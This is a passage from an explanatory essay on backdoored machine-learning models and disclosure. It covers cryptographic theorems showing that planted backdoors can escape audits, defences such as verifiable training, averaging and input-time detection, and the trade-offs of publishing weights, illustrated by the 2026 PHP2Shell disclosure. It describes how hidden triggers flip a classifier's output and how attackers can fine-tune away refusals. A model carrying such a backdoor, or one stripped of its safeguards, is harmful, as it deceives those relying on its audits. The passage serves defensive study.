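The key-holder's advantage depends entirely on other people having limited computing power. An outsider with unlimited computing power could find the key, or something as good, by trying every possibility, and the strength could then never exceed 1.

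An examiner with unlimited computing power could find the key and still not be able to tell whether the model has a backdoor, because honest models of this kind have the same weakness. Every one of them contains pairs of different inputs that it treats as almost identical, and no efficient method can find them. In a backdoored model, somebody knows where one family of these pairs is. Finding a pair by brute force would not show the examiner whether anyone else already knew about it.

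This resembles the earlier case of two banks with identical classifiers. Here, the honest and dishonest procedures produce files so similar on average that a file gives hardly any evidence of whether the supplier was honest.

The argument's last step still holds despite these theorems, because a person who understood the model completely, in the strong sense, would know every such pair of inputs, so the key-holder could not know more about its behaviour. The second step fails for these models if the lattice assumptions hold, because that understanding would require a search that no person or computer could finish. The distinction between efficient and unlimited examiners is a precise counterpart to Humphreys's insistence on judging opacity by what people can do in practice.

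### How far the theorems reach

Most models in use fall outside the white-box theorems described here. The bank's small network breaks two of the three conditions in the 2026 theorem, because its first layer expands 20 inputs to 100 units and its last layer reduces 100 numbers to one. Ordinary classifiers generally have the second problem too. Bogdanov and colleagues note that a network that sorts pictures into ten types would probably have to compress somewhere after the first layer, so they tested one that describes images without classifying them. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could plant white-box undetectable backdoors under every training method.

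The theorems show that a supplier could plant a backdoor, but they give no reason to think that any particular model contains one. Most attackers will probably use cruder methods that leave traces. Auditors have found many planted behaviours in experiments, which is consistent with the proofs because nobody built those behaviours to meet a cryptographic standard. But for models that the theorems do cover, a clean audit should hardly reassure anyone. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

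The theorems don't cover an examiner who watches the training. In the guessing game, the examiner receives the finished model and at most a record of how it was made. A record of the random numbers doesn't help, because tampered numbers look just like honestly generated ones, but someone present when the supplier generated them could have seen where they came from. The theorems don't show that outside-the-box access is useless, although they do suggest that auditors need it from the start, before the supplier writes the records.

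Attackers can also reveal their secret by using it. In the 2022 white-box construction, anyone who sees a single altered input next to the original can work out the key. If one of Snoogle's customers had shown the bank both versions of an application, the bank would have known as much about the backdoor as Snoogle did.

### Defences that need no detection

The bank doesn't have to know whether a backdoor exists in order to protect itself. Choudhary and colleagues urge researchers to work on defences that neutralise backdoors without finding them, and several such defences already exist in theory.

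The bank could control the training. Cryptographic methods let a supplier prove that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data, and checking the proof takes the bank much less work than training would. The white-box attack of 2022 needs only dishonestly chosen random numbers, so the proof must cover the random numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply the numbers, that the supplier prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them together. In a simple version of the shared method, the bank and Snoogle each seal a digit from 0 to 9 in an envelope. Then they open both envelopes, add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random.

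Such proofs currently require considerably more computing from the supplier than training alone. They also require both sides to fix the whole procedure in advance. That suits a bank that knows how to train a classifier and is only renting computers, but not one that hired Snoogle for its expertise, because that bank would be checking only that Snoogle had followed a procedure Snoogle itself had written.

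Training the delivered model a little further is not a reliable way to disrupt a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rebuild any neural network so that its outputs stay the same but the usual method of further training no longer changes it. Whether their white-box backdoors can also survive further training is an open question.

Added noise works by averaging. Suppose the classifier gives each application a score between 0 and 1. To score a request for $20,013, the bank averages the classifier's scores for many requests chosen at random within $100 of that amount. For a request of $20,000, it averages over the range from $19,900 to $20,100. Both ranges are $200 wide and they differ by $13 at either end, so the averages can differ by at most 13/200 = 0.065, whatever Snoogle did to the classifier. A $13 change can therefore no longer turn a clear refusal into a clear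 approval.

This defence requires the bank to know roughly how large Snoogle's changes are. If the customer can change the amount by $500, the two ranges don't overlap and the guarantee no longer holds. Wider ranges would cover larger changes but blur real differences between applicants. The averaged scores also stay accurate only if the right answer changes smoothly from one application to the next, though the bank can check their accuracy on past loans.

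Averaging can also fail when the supplier is malicious. If Snoogle wanted to favour one applicant, it could make the classifier wrong about every application close to that person's. The average would then be wrong too, and the bank's overall accuracy would hardly change.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by querying the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there were none.

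Suppose the correct score for a loan depends only on the amount, and falls by one point for each extra $1,000. An applicant asks for $20,013. The bank ignores the output of Snoogle's model for that amount and runs the model on two other amounts chosen at random, $30,000 and $50,000. The model gives 25 and 5. A straight line through those points gives 34.987 at $20,013, so if the bank requires 40, it refuses the loan. The model may occasionally be wrong at one of the random amounts, so the bank repeats the process and takes the median. If applications have several fields, the bank chooses two random applications that lie on a straight line with the one in question.

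The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the bank can check with a sample of past loans, and the true answers to lie close to a straight-line formula, which the bank has to assume. The researchers prove similar results when the true answers are close to a more complicated polynomial. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including small decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model, not just one answer at a time. But these results also require the bank to know how its inputs are distributed.

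Errors grow when the bank extends the line. With 20 fields, the basic version needs a model that is accurate to 0.0025 points on nearly all applications to guarantee an answer accurate to one point. Snoogle can still choose where the answer falls within that margin, which could matter to an applicant who scores 39.5. An improved version removes this bias on average if the remaining errors in the true answers are random and not malicious.

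Another weakness of this method is that the cases it can repair overlap with those where the bank doesn't need Snoogle. If the bank knows that the truth is close to a straight-line formula, it could fit a readable rule like those Rudin recommends. The repair still takes less work, because the number of questions required doesn't grow with the number of fields, while training a new formula takes more examples for each extra field. But nobody knows such a simple formula for the right replies to a bank's customers, so the method offers little help with the chat assistant.

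### Judging each input as it arrives

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and try to catch the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. In its game, the attacker chooses an honest function, then a referee picks the trigger at random. The attacker must change the function's answer on the trigger and on at most a small share ε of all inputs, including the trigger. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

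The defence depends on the trigger being chosen at random, which limits the attacker. Christiano and colleagues explain that if attackers could pick the trigger, the honest and altered functions would be interchangeable, so no defender could tell which was which.

A defender with unlimited computing power makes more errors when the class of functions is more flexible. The VC dimension measures this flexibility as the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Ignoring constants, the defender's chance of error is about the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. A rule that adds up 20 weighted fields and compares the total with a threshold has a VC dimension of 21, so if the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender is wrong about 21 times in a million. If the VC dimension is a million or more,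 the defender can only guess when faced with the same backdoor.

The defence behind this result trains new functions on random samples of the suspect function's answers, then runs them on the input in question. A rare backdoor will seldom appear in the samples, so the new functions won't learn it. If most of them disagree with the suspect function on that input, the defender flags the input.

This defence still works with limited computing power for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence, which only counts the steps the tree took to reach an answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 end points and each step tests a different yes-or-no value from a random input. An end point 40 steps deep receives about one input in a trillion, so all the end points at least that deep together receive at most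 about one in a billion. An input that reaches one of them is suspicious, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be deep in the tree. The check takes no longer than running the tree. It requires access to the tree's structure, but nobody has to understand the whole tree.

Under cryptographic assumptions similar to those of Kalavasis and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can protect all reasonably small logic circuits, even when given a full description of the circuit and the trigger itself. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all neural networks. Ordinary training may produce only networks that are easier to defend, but nobody has proved that it does.

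## What transparency gives to attackers

Designers who cannot rule out a hidden flaw may want more people to look for it, which requires letting those people see the model. The same information could also help an attacker. Whether disclosure helps designers more than it helps attackers depends largely on who receives it and whether anyone can repair the flaws it reveals.

### Designers, auditors and the public

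The bank could open its classifier to its own designers, to auditors it has vetted, or to everyone. The argument for full transparency requires only that the designers see everything, because its third step concerns what they understand. Giving the designers full access helps attackers only if a designer is dishonest or lets the files leak, though the XZ Utils attack came from a trusted insider.

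Each auditor is another person who might leak the weights, but an auditor who didn't build the model has less reason to excuse its faults. Publishing the weights makes them available to everyone else, including Snoogle's customers, and the bank can't undo it.

Cofone recommends giving each audience different information. The public can see how many people in each group a system approves or refuses, because such figures are extremely hard to exploit. If the bank published its approval rates by age, for example, a dishonest applicant would learn nothing about asking for $20,013. Regulators can receive detailed validation studies, and independent auditors can review the code under confidentiality agreements.

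### The case against relying on secrecy

Kerckhoffs set out his principle in 1883 as one of six requirements for military ciphers. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "The enemy knows the system being used." Security then has to come from a key, a small secret that users can change.

A burglar can buy a combination lock and take it apart but still won't know the combination to someone else's lock of the same design. An owner who thinks someone has seen their combination can set a new one in a minute. If the lock relied only on the secrecy of its design, one stolen lock would endanger every other lock of that design.

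Security researchers use the term "security by obscurity" to criticize reliance on a hidden design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* concedes that hiding a well-built system can make an attack harder, because the attacker must first work out what the system does, but it objects to making secrecy the main protection. A flaw exists even if no one has published an attack on it, and hiding the system leaves the flaw in place for anyone who finds it. In the bank's case, secrecy wouldn't slow Snoogle down, because Snoogle already knows about the backdoor.

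Openness also lets more people look for flaws. Programmers call this idea Linus's Law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through competitions that require entrants to publish their full designs. Researchers broke SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that quantum computers can't crack, before NIST had made it a standard. If its designers had kept it secret, companies might have been using it when someone found the flaw. Other designers also learn from published attacks what to avoid.

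Defenders of openness accept that it has several limits. The longer version of *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* cites the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. Companies that benefit from free software often have little incentive to help maintain it. Most security researchers also oppose full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw as soon as someone finds it. They generally prefer coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developers privately and waits to publish so that they have time to fix the flaw.

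### Flaws without a clean fix

The case for openness is weaker for a trained model than for a cipher, because a model has no small key that its owner can change. If thieves copy a company's weights, training a replacement is expensive, and attacks developed on one model often work on another.

A model's behaviour also depends on its training data. A bank can publish the code of an ordinary loan program without revealing anyone's loan, but to study a learned classifier properly, outsiders may need the loan records too. People can sometimes recover training data from the weights alone. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* says that security researchers have not had to face this problem, because they can usually separate a system's design from its private data.

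The biggest difference from ordinary software is that a flaw in a model may have no clean fix. Programmers can often repair a program by rewriting a few lines and checking that the rest still works. The designer of KataGo, a Go-playing program, knew which positions it misjudged and trained it on them, but adversaries kept finding new ways to beat it.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a secret system has ten flaws, and attackers have a 5% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find at least one is

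1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Publishing the system raises their chance of finding each flaw to 20%. But outside reviewers report eight of the flaws, and the designers fix them before any attacker strikes. Two remain, so the attackers' chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.8² = 36%.

Publication has made the system slightly safer. Now suppose the designers can fix only four of the eight flaws. Six flaws remain, and the attackers' chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%. The reviewers did equally good work in both cases, and only the designers' ability to act on it changed. The security field's experience comes mostly from systems that people can patch, so it is weaker evidence for publishing models that people can't patch.

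### When it helps to hide a choice

The November 2025 experiment with nine attacks and 181 models measured one way openness helps attackers. Attackers did better when their stand-in model and the target either both had defences or both lacked them.

The researchers analysed this contest as two kinds of game. In a Nash game, neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Comparing the expected results of the two games shows what a player loses by revealing its choice.

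The numbers in the following game are made up for illustration and don't come from the experiment. The bank uses either a defended or an undefended classifier, and the attacker prepares on a stand-in that is also either defended or undefended. The table gives the attack's chance of success for each combination.

| Attacker's stand-in | Bank's classifier is defended | Bank's classifier is undefended |
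|---|---|---|
| Defended | 60% | 30% |
| Undefended | 30% | 60% |

If the bank announces its choice, the attacker matches it and succeeds 60% of the time. If the bank tosses a fair coin and hides the result, the attacker matches it only half the time, whichever stand-in they use:

½ × 60% + ½ × 30% = 45%.

Secrecy lowers the attacker's success rate by 15 percentage points, but only if the coin is fair. If the bank used the defended classifier 80% of the time and the attacker knew this, an attack prepared on a defended stand-in would succeed 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54% of the time.

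This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. The bank can publish both classifiers' designs and the fact that it tosses a coin, as long as it hides the result, which serves as its key. But a key with two possible values is very weak. Suppose the attacker can try ten times and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. An attacker who knows the bank's choice succeeds at least once 99.99% of the time. One who doesn't can make five attempts with each stand-in and succeed at least once 99.8% of the time. Hiding the choice therefore helps mainly when the bank can block people after one or two failed attempts.

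In this game, the designers learn nothing by publishing which classifier they use, because they already know. They might learn something by publishing an honest list of its known errors, because an outsider might be able to explain one of them. Designers should therefore consider what both they and an attacker could learn from each disclosure.

### Whether people would game a published rule

People may change their behaviour to get the result they want from a decision rule, even if the rule has no flaw. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* counts this among the new problems that AI brings. Unlike a good cipher, a model can work less well once people know what it rewards.

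Cofone argues that this objection holds only if people can change the criteria, the change is easy, and it doesn't actually improve their standing. A credit model that relies on years of payment history fails the last condition, because someone who improves that history has become a better credit risk. Cofone thinks all three conditions are rarely met at once.

The bank's three-field rule approves anyone whose income − 2 × debts + 3 × years at the current address is at least 40, with income and debts in thousands of dollars. An applicant who earns $30,000, owes $5,000 and has lived in one place for six years scores 30 − 10 + 18 = 38, so the bank refuses her. If she knows the rule, she can see that paying off $1,000 of debt would raise her score to 40.

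If she pays it out of her wages over a few months, she becomes a slightly safer borrower, and the published rule has done some good. If she pays it with $1,000 borrowed from her brother, who doesn't report the loan, her score rises just as much but she still owes the same amount. Borrowing from him takes an afternoon, so it meets all of Cofone's conditions. The other fields are harder to game. She can't easily raise her income for one application, and she can't turn six years at an address into seven without waiting or lying.

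So the bank could publish the rule and ask about private loans, at some risk that applicants would lie. But anyone who knew about Snoogle's backdoor could use it by asking for an extra $13, which is easy, costs almost nothing and doesn't make them more creditworthy. The bank should tell its designers and auditors about the backdoor at once, but tell the public only after it has withdrawn or repaired the classifier.

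The objection is much stronger for a fraud detector. Suppose the bank blocks any transfer above $10,000, and any above $2,000 to an account the customer added in the last 24 hours. A thief who has taken over a customer's account and knows these limits can add a new recipient, wait a day and send $9,900. The thief can easily change both the amount and the timing of the transfer while still stealing the money.

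Hiding the limits would only slow a patient thief. Someone who knew the main limit was between $0 and $12,800 could find it to within $100 in seven attempts by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. But every blocked transfer would give the bank a chance to notice. The bank could also change its limits at random each day, as it did with the coin, so that what the thief learned would be out of date by the next day.

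Even here, the bank could publish how many honest customers it blocks and whether it blocks some groups more than others, because neither figure reveals the limits. Officials also can't use the objection to keep everything about a system secret just because they call it a fraud detector. In Rotterdam's welfare model, being young raised the risk score more than any other factor, and people can't change their age to game the model.

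### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a free programming language whose code anyone can read. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had named PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the developers saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while one of them was fixing a problem from an outside audit. If a request used up its allowed memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The security team suspected that an attacker might exploit this but knew of no way to do it. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing software. The team made decisions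 by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled repeatedly for months.

In August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP using AI, showed that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on the same day. Until then, the developers had complete, readable code and knew where the weakness was, but not how much damage it could do. KataGo's designer had been in much the same position, knowing that Go programs had trouble with rings before anyone showed how to exploit it.

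The developers planned a coordinated disclosure, in which they gave the fix in advance to large web hosts and to distributors, which package PHP for others, and asked them to keep it secret until the release. This worked until about two days before the planned date. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, rumours then spread on social media, and Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Early on 21 October the distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix, hours before everyone else could get it. The foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix while other users were still waiting.

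Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended releasing the fix early by pointing to reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports didn't hold up. Later evidence does show attempts before the release, the first on 17 October, four days before the fixes, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. That does not necessarily justify the early release, because it protected Chainguard's own customers and exposed everyone else.

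The early attempts also show the limits of secrecy. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found the flaws, even perfect secrecy would not have stopped them.

The wave of attacks across the web that many people feared had not come by 26 October. By then, the security company CrowdSec had seen 1,187 internet addresses try to exploit the flaws, 17 of them before the flaws were officially public, but it had found no mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). No public attack worked reliably on a standard PHP installation.

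Later reports describe real but mostly targeted damage. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (29 October 2026) reported that the security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, found 24 compromised firewalls, which are devices that filter a network's traffic. Two appeared to belong to an organisation connected to the US government. The attackers had narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 and written an attack for that product. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reported that attackers had also reached password data at a European government body and showed signs of using AI agents.

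After the October fixes, the developers patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because an earlier fix was incomplete, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same attack path. In December, security specialists were still debating whether the October alarm had been an overreaction (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

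PHP's history gives some support to both sides. Its code was open for more than a decade while it contained the flaws, so publication alone did not attract enough reviewers with the right skills. But once capable outsiders looked, they showed the developers how urgent the problem was, and the developers fixed it in about ten weeks, after two years of failing to. AI tools will probably make such searches easier for both defenders and attackers. That makes it more dangerous to leave a known flaw unfixed just because nobody has yet found a way to exploit it.

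### Staged disclosure, vetted access and published weights

The PHP case is the best argument for staged disclosure, in which defenders learn of a flaw first so they can act before attackers do. Whittaker says the process probably prevented many break-ins, even though the secret leaked at the end. Staged disclosure could work even better for a model that runs only on its maker's computers, because one update protects every user at once. PHP's developers couldn't update users' systems themselves, and Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix.

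Staging is difficult when no fix exists, because the delay has no natural end. Designers can meanwhile protect people in other ways, such as limiting how often someone can query the model or having a person check unusual cases. The bank could switch off Snoogle's classifier, return to its three-field rule and then publish what it had found. A company whose main product was the flawed model would find it much harder to do the same.

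Vetted access suits flaws that designers can't fix. Auditors can study the weights and training records for as long as they need without having to publish anything that would help an attacker. Of the three remedies, it gives designers the most help for the least exposure, provided the people with access are competent and honest.

Vetting doesn't prevent mistakes or conflicts of interest. Calif and Chainguard were trusted participants in the PHP disclosure, and both revealed something early. A company may also choose auditors who are unlikely to embarrass it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* notes that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. Vetted access is more convincing if a regulator or another independent body chooses at least some of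 the auditors.

The first argument for publishing weights is that anyone can then look for flaws without asking permission, including people no company would choose for the job, and can report them without fear of losing access. The outsiders who discovered how to beat KataGo could train against it as much as they liked because it was public. A bank with its own copy of a model can also keep running the version it has tested, whereas a supplier that hosts the model could change it overnight.

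Kerckhoffs's principle offers another reason to publish a model's weights. Attackers can steal weights, and if a model is safe only while its weights stay secret, its designers may find out too late that they have leaked. Designers who expect to publish have to plan from the start for attackers with full access.

Full transparency gives attackers a private copy of the model, on which they can try any number of attacks without being seen or blocked. They can calculate gradients directly and train the model further to remove its refusals. Attacks they develop on it may also work on models whose weights are secret. The designers can release a corrected version, but they can't make anyone delete their copies of the original, and an attacker who has found a useful flaw in the original has reason to keep it.

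AOL and Netflix both released user records that were supposed to be anonymous, but reporters identified a person in AOL's records and researchers identified people in Netflix's. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* presents this as a success for openness, because organisations learned from the published attacks to be more careful. That is fair, but it didn't help the people whose records had already been released. Publishing a model's weights can expose its training data in a similar way, so a bank that published a classifier trained on its customers' loans would be putting those customers' privacy at risk.

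The strength of these objections depends on the model. The bank should publish its three-field rule, which contains no customer records and is simple enough to correct in a day. The network is less suitable for publication because outsiders could use its 12,301 numbers to find exploitable loan applications faster than the bank could retrain it. The argument for starting with vetted access is stronger still for a language model that could help people do serious harm. The company can still publish the weights a year later if auditors find little to worry about, but it can't return to vetted access once the weights are public.
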